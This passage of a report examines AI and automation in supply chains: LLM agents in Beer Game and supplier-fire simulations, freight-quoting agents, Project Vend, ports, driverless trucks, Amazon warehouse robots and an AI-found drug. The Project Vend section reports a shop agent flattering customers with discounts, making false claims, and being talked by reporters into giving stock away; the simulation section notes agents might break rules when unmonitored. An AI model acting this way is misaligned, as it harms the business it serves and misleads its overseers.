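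The importer would lose about 3 × 4 = 12 units of supply in a port closure, so at a 50% chance of closure its expected loss is 6 units. In simulations with 1,000 patterns of demand, the best response was for the importer alone to add 3 units of stock, about half its expected loss. This reduced the expected cost by only about 1%. When all four companies added stock in response to the warning, costs always rose, because the retailer and wholesaler depleted the importer's stock just before the port closed.

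Each AI model then ran all four companies through 10 of these patterns of demand.

| Chain | Cost in normal weather, compared with the order-up-to rule | Extra units ordered on days 11–15 if the update is 70% | Change in expected cost from having warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with a buffer of the expected loss | same | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% higher | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% higher | 25.7 | +26.3 |
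| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% higher | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% higher | 33.1 | +169.4 |

Warnings raised the cost of the Opus and Sonnet chains under all 10 patterns of demand. The increase for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. On average, no model gained from the warnings, even when the port really closed.

Sonnet did worst because its agents placed only 27% of their extra orders in time to beat the port closure and kept ordering more while the port was shut. The wholesaler took stock from the importer, whose backlog tripled when the port closed after a 70% update. Sonnet's agents also took little account of goods already on the way, and at two levels of the supply chain they ordered more when more was coming. The Sonnet retailer's reasons still sounded sensible. On day 11 it proposed ordering slightly above average "to build a small buffer", but small buffers at four companies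 over several days added up to far too much stock.

Joo and colleagues gave the simple rule an advantage by tuning its targets for this exact pattern of demand, which stayed the same throughout. They also ran all the models at low reasoning effort with a single prompt. A prompt that combined each agent's stock, backlog and outstanding orders into one number might have helped.

In normal weather, all four AI chains cost less than a chain run by a rule based on how people play the Beer Game. Their orders also varied less than customer demand at every echelon, so they caused no bullwhip effect until the warnings arrived. This fits Long and colleagues' finding that agents can beat students. A shop with steady demand might still save more by using a formula that costs almost nothing to run, with a language model to flag unusual events.

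### A fire at the supplier

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models in a supply chain where a company that runs out of stock loses the sale. In each game, four agents ran the companies for 12 periods. In half the games, a fire destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods.

With or without the fire, every model amplified the swings in customer demand. At the retailer, the variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand, and at the supplier it was 13 to 179 times. Much of this came from ordering in batches. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed a large order, although the game charged no fee per order that would have made batches worthwhile. Each model still filled at least 94% of customer demand in every game.

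The agents mostly obeyed the rules, and no model had more than 7 orders blocked in 288 decisions. A keyword search of their public messages found no proposals for secret payments. But Amar told the agents that the game recorded violations, so the result may not apply to agents that believe they are not monitored.

More troubling, the results varied widely when Amar replayed the fire games with GPT-6 Luna, using the same customer demand and instructions. In one pair of games, the supplier's bullwhip ratio was 8.0 the first time and 134.2 the second. In one set of games, the fire seemed to make Luna's factory orders about six times as variable, but in the other it made almost no difference. With only three patterns of demand, Amar could not tell how a particular model responds to a fire.

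Amar also found an ordinary software fault. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed because the model reached its output limit before it finished answering, and the game recorded each failure as an order for zero units. The same fault could cause expensive shortages in a real firm.

### What managers will hand over

The planning software company RELEX Solutions commissioned a survey of 514 retail, manufacturing and supply chain leaders in January 2026. *AI Moves Into Core Supply Chain Decisions as Volatility Persists* (RELEX Solutions, 2026) reports that only 10% would trust AI to make fully independent supply chain decisions, while 54% wanted it to make recommendations and leave the final decision to people. In the UK, Germany and France, 15% would trust fully independent decisions, according to Retail Times. RELEX has an interest in making AI look popular, so the low figures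 are more convincing than its finding that 67% had become more confident in using AI. The question also covers all supply chain decisions together, so a manager who said no might still let software handle routine orders such as paper towels.

Firms automated forecasting long before they considered AI agents. McDaniel (2026), an adviser at the research firm Gartner, spoke to dozens of supply chain executives at two conferences. They agreed that their firms had used AI for at least a decade, largely machine learning that produces forecasts. But most firms had no autonomous process that acted on the forecasts. The software may predict sales of 500 units next week, but a planner still decides what to buy. McDaniel concludes that very little supply chain work is autonomous, although eight in ten executives in a Gartner survey expected autonomous business to be dominant by 2030.

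The executives who spoke to McDaniel blamed slow adoption and poor data more than the technology. The same database field can mean different things in two parts of a company. *Supply Chain Planning 2026*, a Boston Consulting Group report (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026), describes a medical technology company whose planning software had the wrong lead times and an incomplete record of stock. The software's plans called for far too much production, and planners had to override them by hand. After the company corrected the data and improved its planning process, the demand signal fell by about $100 million. If an agent had carried out the original plans, the company might have made a lot of stock it didn't need.

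Garro and colleagues surveyed more than 180 planning leaders in late 2025. Only 7% counted agents or generative AI among the technologies that had brought the most value, compared with 74% for dashboards and reporting. Even the most advanced firms kept people responsible for difficult trade-offs and important decisions. Garro and colleagues work for a consultancy that helps firms reorganise, so they have a reason to say that technology alone isn't enough, but McDaniel heard much the same from the executives.

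### Freight quotes and supplier contracts

Some firms have handed narrower tasks over to AI agents completely. C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker, finds carriers to move other companies' goods and says it manages 37 million shipments a year. It has more than 30 agents for jobs such as quoting prices, taking orders, booking appointments and tracking loads. The company reports that they deliver a quote in 32 seconds and process an order in 90 seconds.

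Quoting shows why this can be profitable. The company's main North American division receives about 600,000 requests a year. Staff used to answer 60% to 65% of them, according to FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*, and the agent now answers them all. That is at least 210,000 more quotes a year. Many may not win any business, but the company had no chance of winning business from requests it left unanswered. The chief executive, Dave Bozeman, told Fortune (2026) that people had taken up to 20 minutes to produce a quote.

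Another group of agents deals with missed pickups of goods that share a truck with other customers' shipments. In a presentation by C.H. Robinson (2026), when a shipment has no pickup confirmation, an agent asks the carrier whether it collected the goods. If the carrier replies, for instance, that the goods weren't ready, the software works out what to do next. The process includes a human step for exceptions. C.H. Robinson says the agents have automated 95% of the checks and reduced return trips by 42%.

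C.H. Robinson has moved staff to other work as a result. In another interview with Fortune (2026), Bozeman said that "hundreds of people" had once tracked loads, scheduled appointments and answered quotes, and that mature agents now did this. In McKinsey's *Discipline meets disruption*, he said that productivity had risen by more than 40% since the end of 2022. He credits both AI and the company's methods for finding and removing waste. In October 2026, the company extended its agents to global freight. The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026) reports that they cut quoting times from days to minutes.

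These figures measure speed and volume. They don't show how often an agent quotes a price too low to cover the cost of the truck, which would be a better test of whether it can work alone. The tasks also depend less on one another than the orders in the Beer Game do. A bad quote may lose money on one load, but it doesn't usually make the next quote worse.

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to negotiate with individually, so it used software from Pactum to negotiate with smaller ones by chat. A 2022 Harvard Business Review article, co-written by a Walmart executive, reported on a pilot with 89 suppliers. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated. People chose the suppliers and decided what the chatbot could offer. A failed negotiation did little harm, because many of these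 suppliers would otherwise have stayed on standard terms.

### A shop run by Claude

In Project Vend, Anthropic tested whether an AI model could run a very small business. In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It decided what to stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and talked to customers over Slack. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, ran the experiment with Anthropic and did the physical work.

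The shop Claude ran lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It once claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic thought training Claude to be helpful had probably made it too willing to agree with customers.

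In a second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and gave the shop better tools. Claude could see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before promising anything to a customer. The shop now rarely had a losing week. Anthropic thought the required procedures had helped most, but it had also changed the models and tools, so the effects are hard to separate.

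A second agent, acting as chief executive, was much less useful. It was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Both agents ran on similar models and had similar weaknesses. Both also supported a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

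Customers who tried to trick the agent remained a problem. When Anthropic put a similar shop in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded the agent to give away most of its stock, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt. Today's models are much more capable than the ones in these trials, so they may be harder to fool. But a business that sells to the public will meet people who keep trying until something works. A firm could limit the damage by capping the agent's budget, as in the Beer Game, or by requiring a person to approve any sale below cost.

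## Moving and making goods without people

In Project Vend, Claude decided what the shop should sell, but people stocked the shelves. A full supply chain involves far more of this physical work. For example, a factory in one country might assemble an electric shaver for a customer in another. The shaver then crosses the sea in a container, travels by truck to a warehouse and is delivered to the customer's door. Machines do part of the work at every stage, and they tend to do best with large, uniform objects that can be handled the same way whatever is inside.

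### Lights-out factories

A lights-out factory could run in the dark because nobody works in it. Lists of such factories often include a Philips shaver plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands, and say that it has 128 robot arms and that the only people working there are nine quality inspectors. But John Markoff reported in *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (The New York Times, 2012) that the plant had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a Philips plant in China where people assembled shavers by hand.

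Cutting the workforce by 90% is a very large change, but the several dozen people who remained would still need lighting. In both accounts, people also checked for defects. One robot arm repeatedly bent connector wires into the same shape, so engineers would probably have had to change the tools and programs to make a redesigned shaver.

The term fits the Japanese robot maker Fanuc better. It says its machine tools can cut parts unattended for up to 720 hours, or 30 days. Before the next run, though, somebody has to supply metal, replace worn tools and repair whatever broke.

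### Containers

Shipping containers should be easy for machines to handle because they come in a few standard sizes with the same corner fittings. At an automated terminal, driverless vehicles carry them between the ship and the yard, and automatic cranes stack them. Dockworkers usually still attach and remove the rods and locks that hold containers in place on deck.

In *Container Port Automation* (2021), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. McKinsey had found in *The future of automated ports* (2018) that automated ports had 15% to 35% lower operating costs but were also 7% to 15% less productive.

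Suppose five cranes, each moving 30 containers an hour, unload 3,000 containers from a ship in 20 hours. If automation makes the terminal 10% less productive, the ship stays for about 22 hours. The terminal's owner may accept the longer stay in return for a smaller wage bill, but the shipping company gains nothing from it.

The effect on jobs is disputed. Two studies from 2022 examined the same two automated terminals at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. One, commissioned by the employers' association, found that dockworkers' paid hours had grown more than twice as fast there as at the ports' other terminals. The other, funded by the dockworkers' union, estimated that automation had eliminated more than 500 full-time jobs a year. Both could be right, because a terminal that attracts more cargo can employ more people than before but fewer than it would have without the machines.

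### Driverless trucks

In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) sees "signs of life" in the industry, mainly at the American company Aurora. He recalls that only a few years ago the industry was full of failed companies, even though driving a truck between cities looks fairly easy to automate, since most of the journey follows a known highway.

Aurora began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. At first it drove only in daylight and good weather, and it added night driving that summer. Within weeks of the launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, but that person only observed. Aurora's second-generation system, which entered service in July 2026, uses trucks from another manufacturer, International, so Paccar's request doesn't apply to them.

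By June 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 autonomous miles, according to Paxton. The company plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, as CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports, and the freight carrier Hirschbach intends to add 500 in 2027 and 2028. Roush, which builds the trucks, aims to be building them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

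Aurora's finances suggest that autonomous trucking is still at an early stage. In the second quarter of 2026, the company lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million. It aims to charge more than $2 a mile when it runs the trucks itself. At $2 a mile, all 440,000 autonomous miles would have brought in $880,000, less than half of the quarter's revenue, so most of its revenue probably comes from trips with a person at the wheel.

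The plan also depends on heavy use of each truck. Aurora expects its truck service to be earning about $80 million a year once it has the 200 trucks, or $400,000 per truck. At $2 a mile, each truck would have to cover 200,000 miles a year, or nearly 550 miles every day. A solo human driver typically covers around 100,000 miles a year, because American rules require ten hours off after at most 11 hours of driving.

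People still do most of the work at each end of the trip. Warehouse staff usually load and unload the trailer. Under a standard from the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents roadside inspectors, trained staff also have to inspect a driverless truck before it sets out. This inspection replaces the checks a driver would have made.

Kodiak, another American company, first used its driverless trucks to haul sand on private roads in the West Texas oilfields, where it could control more of the surroundings. For long-haul highway routes, it is preparing a safety case, a structured argument that the trucks are safe enough, with evidence for each part. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported in September that the safety case was 93% complete and that the company expected to launch by the end of the year. The remaining 7% could include some of the hardest points.

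Permission for autonomous trucks varies by state. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test them, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

### A good average and a bad day

Aurora's 440,000 miles are still far too few to establish how safe its trucks are. Large trucks in the United States are involved in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles. A fleet with ten times that rate would still have a more than 90% chance of driving 440,000 miles without a fatal crash.

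Waymo's driverless cars have a much longer record. By June 2026, they had covered more than 270 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers by the company's own analysis, Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). California barred them from its freeways in November, after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

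Waymo's cars share the same software, so if one misreads a road closure, others might do the same. The whole fleet may then have to be taken off the freeway, which wouldn't happen after one human driver's mistake. A freight company that relied entirely on one driverless system would face the same risk, and its warehouses could run short of stock even if its trucks had an excellent average record.

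### Why shelves moved before items

In 2012, Amazon bought Kiva, whose robots could bring goods to people without having to grasp individual items. A low robot drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a workstation. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2024) describes how a person there takes out the item the customer ordered. Previously, people walked around the warehouse to find items.

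A shelf-carrying robot follows markers on the floor and always lifts the same kind of object from below, so its task is the same whatever the shelves hold. Amazon's Hercules model, which reached six European sites within three months in 2017, can carry about 567 kg and is only about 20 cm tall.

Picking single items is much harder for a robot arm. One warehouse may hold more than a million different products, and new ones keep arriving. At a contest Amazon held in 2016, the best robot picked about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). The 2017 winner took 30 seconds per attempt and succeeded 72% of the time.

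Amazon's fleet still reflects this difference. In October 2026 it had more than a million robots, most of which move things, but only several thousand arms that pick up goods or parcels. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) takes these figures from an interview with Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon Robotics. Arms therefore make up less than 1% of the fleet, although Amazon expects to more than double their number in 2026.

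DeepFleet, a model that helps direct Amazon's mobile robots, learns by predicting where robots will be, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*. Amazon expects it to reduce the fleet's travel time by 10%, Tom's Hardware reports in *Amazon just deployed its one millionth robot in its warehouses*. That would save nine seconds when a robot takes 90 seconds to deliver a set of shelves, but the person at the workstation can't pick any faster if several robots are already queuing there. DeepFleet may let Amazon use fewer robots, but it doesn't replace pickers.

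Packed parcels are easier to handle than loose goods. Robotic arms called Robin lift them from a pile with suction cups, and together handled up to 6 million a day by 2023, according to Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*. The engineers first gave Robin rules, such as taking the largest or the highest parcel, then trained a model on earlier attempts to predict which grip would work. In a test with about 1.16 million picks for each method, the model raised the success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%. At 6 million picks a day, that would prevent about 87,000 failures daily.

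### Filling a crowded shelf

Amazon's Vulcan robots put goods into the company's fabric shelves and take them out. Each compartment may hold several unrelated products, kept in by elastic bands. Dresser compares the task to finding a key in a drawer full of keys, which people do partly by touch. Vulcan has force sensors so that it can use touch too.

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot that fills the shelves. A person first checks each item for damage and puts it on a conveyor, which takes it to a rack with 32 slots. Cameras photograph the shelves, and software estimates how much room the robot could make in each compartment. The software then chooses which item to put in which compartment, and how. One machine pulls the elastic bands aside while another slides in a thin metal plank, pushes the existing goods over if necessary and feeds in the new item.

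The robot succeeded in 85.9% of 100,000 attempts. In another 9.3%, it kept hold of the item and could try again later. Most of the remaining attempts ended with an item on the floor. The robot succeeded 91% of the time when there was already enough space, but only 67% when it had to push other items aside. After accounting for failures and the time each attempt took, that is about 290 items an hour when there was enough space and 156 when there wasn't, excluding the time needed to change shelves.

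Overall, each robot stored 224 items an hour in March 2025, almost as many as the 243 stored by each person on the same floor. One person can check and feed items for three robots, which together would store about 670 an hour, nearly three times as many as one person working by hand. This comparison leaves out the people who clear jams and pick up dropped goods.

The error rates matter more as the system grows. Amazon's staff store items more than 14 billion times a year, and the robot is meant to handle 80% of items. At the error rates in the test, robots working at that scale would drop items about 420 million times a year and damage them about 27 million times.

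### Taking one item out

Removing a particular item is harder still, because the robot can't choose whichever one is convenient. *Vulcan Pick* (Park, Kulick and colleagues) describes a system that tries to reject difficult requests in advance. It uses photographs of the shelves to check that the item is recognisable and unobstructed, that there is room to move it out, and that a suction cup could grip it. Requests that fail these checks go to people. Without the checks, in more than 60% of cases the robot could not find a safe way to take the item.

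Even with the check, many requests went wrong later. From January to March 2025, the warehouse assigned 6,561 requests to the robot.

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot took out the item | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Robot tried and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| Robot opened the bands but found no safe way to take the item | 1,246 | 19.0% |
| Problem with the bands or a system fault | 158 | 2.4% |

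The robot succeeded in 90.9% of the cases where it tried to remove something, but it completed only 71.5% of the requests that had passed the check. The second figure is a better measure of how much work the robot takes from people, though it excludes requests that didn't pass. The system's designers wanted it to handle up to 80% of all requests. If 80% passed the check and the robot completed 71.5% of those, it would complete about 57% of all requests.

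Amazon says its Vulcan robot can handle about three quarters of the company's products and can request human help with the rest. That figure covers the products Vulcan can handle in principle, but it may still be unable to reach a particular item, such as a bottle of shampoo behind a box.

When a robot fails to pick an item, a person has to take over the request, and a mobile robot has to carry the shelves to another workstation. Park and colleagues warn that these extra trips could cause congestion. So a robot that saves a few seconds when it succeeds could slow down the warehouse if it fails often enough.

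The trial ran for six months, about six hours a day on weekdays, and handled only around 15 requests an hour, so it is better evidence of accuracy than of speed. The robots may well have improved since. Dresser expects Amazon to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

### When automation doesn't pay

By late February 2026, Amazon had also stopped using Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robotic arms that it had introduced in October 2025, in its operations, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). The update gives no reason but says that Amazon will continue to use the underlying technology.

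Kroger, an American supermarket company, hired the British firm Ocado to equip large automated warehouses for online grocery orders. In November 2025, Kroger announced that it would close three of them, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, and take a charge of about $2.6 billion. It planned to rely more on its shops and on delivery companies, and to keep automated warehouses where enough customers lived nearby.

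An automated warehouse costs nearly as much to own when it is quiet as when it is busy. If the building and its robots cost $200,000 a week, that is $5 an order with 40,000 orders but $20 with 10,000, so the warehouse can lose money even when the robots work as intended. A shop that pays people to collect groceries can reduce their hours when orders fall.

The same reasoning may help explain why Amazon still hires so many people at its busiest time of year. A robot bought for December still has to be paid for in June, when it may sit idle. Amazon planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States in late 2026, up from 250,000 a year earlier, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. Robots may still have saved labour, because Amazon might have needed even more people without them. The increase is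 also compatible with the company's reported ambition to automate 75% of its operations, which Nusca (2025) discusses in *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*.

### Who deals with the exceptions

A van driver usually takes the shaver from the warehouse to the customer. A driverless car can drop a passenger on the right street to walk to the door, but someone has to carry a parcel there. That person may also have to deal with a locked gate, a dog or a flat with no number.

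The last stretch, to the customer's door, lacks the controlled spaces and standard objects that helped machines elsewhere. Controlled spaces include warehouse floors with markers and private oilfield roads, while standard objects include containers and sets of shelves. Companies created much of this order themselves, often decades before introducing robots, but they can't standardize every customer's front steps.

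Even in controlled spaces, people handle the exceptions, just as a student at A-Lab gets a message when a rack jams. BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines* describes robots as transferring work. They remove miles of walking and some lifting, but create jobs in maintenance, engineering and floor monitoring, and may increase the pace at the workstations where people remain.

The work left to those people could also become harder. Suppose four in five items are easy and take a picker 10 seconds each, while the rest take 30. The average is 14 seconds. If robots take half of the easy items, the picker's average rises to about 17 seconds, and keeping the old target would require pickers to work faster on a harder mix of items. Robots would have taken 40% of the items but only about 29% of the picking time, so counting the items a robot handles can overstate how much human work it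 replaces.

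## From a laboratory result to a delivered product

Before a laboratory result can be sold as a product, researchers have to reproduce it and engineers have to make it work at a larger scale. The maker may also have to prove that the product is safe, get it approved, set up production and find customers. In materials science, *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) puts the typical time from a laboratory discovery to a commercial product at 10 to 20 years.

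### A drug with an AI-found target

Rentosertib is an experimental pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks, TNIK, and to design the molecule.

Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* how they found the target with a program called PandaOmics. The program combined data from patients' tissue with maps of protein interactions and text from papers, trials and grant applications. The researchers limited the search to kinases, a class of enzymes, and asked for new targets that a small molecule could reach. TNIK ranked first. To validate the method, they had trained models on data up to a certain date and checked whether the models predicted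 the targets that drug companies took up later. This tests whether software can predict the industry's interests, which may differ from what works in patients.

A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket the researchers had picked in TNIK. Laboratories made and tested some of them. The first molecules bound tightly to TNIK but dissolved poorly, and the liver would have cleared them too quickly. Further rounds led to rentosertib, which reduced scarring in mice and rats.

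The work took about 18 months, from target search to the choice of a development candidate. Insilico Medicine (2026) gives the usual time for early drug discovery as 2.5 to 4 years, while *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives 3 to 5. So AI probably saved 1 to 3.5 years, though nobody ran a conventional project on the same disease for comparison.

### What 71 patients could show

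The company first tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers. It was then tested, again mainly for safety, in a phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 22 sites in China. The patients were randomly assigned to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks.

| Group | Patients | Patients with any adverse event | Patients with a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
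| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

These figures come from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) and include all adverse events during treatment, whether or not the drug caused them. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the adverse events that most often led patients to stop treatment. There were seven serious cases among the 18 patients on the highest single dose and three among the 17 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small.

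The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. Those intervals imply a difference between the groups of roughly −10 to 250 mL. The result is promising but weak evidence that the drug works.

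### "The speed of traffic"

A phase 3 trial in China, in which 320 patients will receive either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, should give a much clearer answer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient. The company skipped a phase 2b trial, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Phase 2b trials usually help settle the dose, so skipping one may save time but means starting a long trial with less evidence.

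Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls the trial's design "surprisingly traditional". Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI helps a great deal before there is a drug candidate, but afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

| Step | When | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Late 2019 | Software ranked the candidates, within limits people set |
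| Designing the molecule | Within about 18 months of starting the target search | Software proposed structures and shortened the search; laboratories made and tested them |
| First safety trials | Completed within 30 months of starting the target search | Volunteers still had to take the drug |
| Phase 2a trial | Results published in June 2025 | Conventional trial |
| Phase 3 trial | September 2026 to December 2029, if on schedule | Conventional trial |
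| Application and approval | March to September 2030, if the trial succeeds | The decision stays with regulators |

On this schedule, nearly eleven years would pass between finding the target and winning approval. The company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, 26 months after the first, and thinks it will need about 50 sites, each enrolling roughly one patient every four months. Enrolment would therefore take longer than any one patient's treatment. Software that found suitable patients sooner could shorten enrolment, but each patient would still have to take the pills for a year.

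AI may also fail to improve a drug's chances once trials begin. AJMC reports that Zhavoronkov and his colleagues acknowledged that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs. Insilico Medicine has chosen 31 candidates, of which 13 have clearance for human trials and only rentosertib has reached phase 3. Many of the others are probably too recent to have got that far.

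Approval wouldn't guarantee sales either. The two established drugs for the disease, nintedanib and pirfenidone, have side effects and limited benefits, but they are about to lose patent protection and become cheaper. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* reports that this would make them hard to displace. Rentosertib might instead be sold alongside them. Patients in the phase 2a trial continued their standard medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

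### A kit already on sale

One product of a self-driving laboratory has already reached the market. Ginkgo Bioworks' CFPS Economy kit contains a reagent mix that the company developed by connecting OpenAI's model to its automated laboratory. The kit is for cell-free protein synthesis, the same process used in the GPT-5 study. It supplies the bacterial lysate and other ingredients, and the customer adds DNA for the protein they want.

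Ginkgo Bioworks' *Cell Free Protein Synthesis Kits* lists it beside a more expensive kit with a higher yield.

| | AI-optimised Economy kit | Premium kit |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 1 mL | $90 | $300 |
| Price of 100 mL | $5,400 | $18,000 |
| Highest advertised yield | 1.5 g/L | 3 g/L |
| Price per gram of protein at that yield, buying 100 mL | $36,000 | $60,000 |

At those yields, the cheaper kit makes about 67% more protein per dollar. The company advertises a more cautious "over 40%". Both prices are far above the study's ingredient cost of $422 per gram, because a shop price also has to cover manufacturing, testing, storage, staff and profit. Smith and colleagues warn that shop prices and ingredient costs aren't directly comparable.

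A cheaper recipe may have little effect on the kit's price. The kit sells for $54,000 a litre in the largest size, while the ingredients of the cheapest mixture in the study cost about $1,283 a litre, including DNA. If the kit's ingredients cost about the same, they make up only 2.4% of the price, and cutting their cost by another 40% would let Ginkgo reduce the price by about 1%. A higher yield would matter much more to customers because it would give them more protein from the same kit.

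R&D World takes the sale as a sign that Ginkgo considers the result commercially viable. Sales figures would be better evidence that customers agree.

The kit reached the market quickly in part because it avoided the slowest steps. Ginkgo sells it for research only and prohibits its use in people, animals, diagnosis and food, so it needed no clinical trials. The company also already had an online shop and similar products. Customers can use the kit in 20-microlitre reactions, the volume the robots tested, so the recipe doesn't have to work in a large tank.

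### Why a recipe may fail in a larger vessel

A product that a factory makes by the tonne has to go through scale-up. Oxygen enters a still liquid through its surface, and heat often leaves through the container walls, but a reaction uses oxygen and produces heat throughout the liquid. If a container's volume grows by a factor of k and its shape stays the same, its surface per litre falls by a factor of the cube root of k. Going from a 20-microlitre well to a 20-litre tank multiplies the volume by a million, so each litre has a hundredth of the surface. A mixture that stayed cool and well supplied with oxygen in the well could overheat or run short of oxygen in the tank.

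Mixing is also harder in larger vessels, because the time a molecule needs to spread by diffusion grows with the square of the distance. Crossing 10 cm takes 10,000 times as long as crossing 1 mm. Engineers add stirrers, air bubbles and cooling, but these add new settings to adjust. Ginkgo's staff grew the bacteria for the lysate in 5-litre vessels that controlled temperature, oxygen, acidity, sugar and foam. The individual wells where GPT-5's recipes ran had none of these controls.

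The shape of a container can affect yield. Reactions of 20 microlitres had yields several times higher in tubes than in the wells of 384-well plates. The tubes had 5 square millimetres of surface for each cubic millimetre of liquid, compared with 1 in the wells. Because the volumes were the same, the comparison shows the effect of shape, although OpenAI explains the difference by saying that larger scales generally provide more oxygen and better mixing. The study didn't test whether the recipes work at a volume of one litre.

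Scale-up is hard for a self-driving laboratory partly because large experiments are expensive. At $1,283 a litre, the ingredients for a plate of 384 small reactions cost about $10, while those for 384 one-litre reactions would cost about $490,000. All 480 plates in the study held less than four litres of reaction mixture in total, so a single 5-litre test would use more than all of them combined. The software may therefore have only a handful of large tests to learn from, compared with thousands of small ones.

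Cell-free synthesis can still work at commercial scale. Smith and colleagues note that a manufacturer uses it to produce luvelta, an antibody joined to a drug. Once engineers have settled on a process, machines can repeat it, as they do in automated factories, but finding conditions that work at the new scale is harder.

One solution is to avoid enlarging the reaction. In a flow reactor, liquid passes continuously through a narrow channel, so a chemist can make more by running it longer or adding channels. King cites a 2024 study in which an automated flow platform optimised yield and scale-up together. PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory at North Carolina State University, also uses small channels to make lead-free nanocrystals. In StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, developer Milad Abolhasani calls PoLARIS "a miniature materials factory" because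 it can find a way to make a material and then keep producing it.

Here the machine that found the recipe can keep using it for production. But a small channel carrying 1 mL a minute delivers only about 1.4 litres a day, so a plant that needed 1,400 litres a day would have to run a thousand of them and keep solids from blocking any. Someone would also have to design a product that uses the crystals and persuade a company to buy it.

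Researchers can also test materials under more realistic conditions from the start. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes seven self-driving laboratories that Sargent and colleagues built, including one for scale-up. In two hours, the team tested 30 catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into other chemicals. They ran the tests in membrane electrode assemblies, which resemble the cells in working electrolysers, so good results should be more likely to carry over to a real device. The team also built human expertise into the learning loop, which the paper presents as the key innovation.

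### Who restocks the laboratory

A self-driving laboratory also buys supplies through its own supply chain. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables cost more than staff in such laboratories, so good purchasing could matter a great deal.

At Ginkgo, information about supplies reached the experiment planner automatically. The software checked designs against the stock and stored each reagent's concentration and unit cost. From Step 3, GPT-5 also received the reagents' lot numbers, which could help it identify when a poor result came from a bad batch rather than the recipe.

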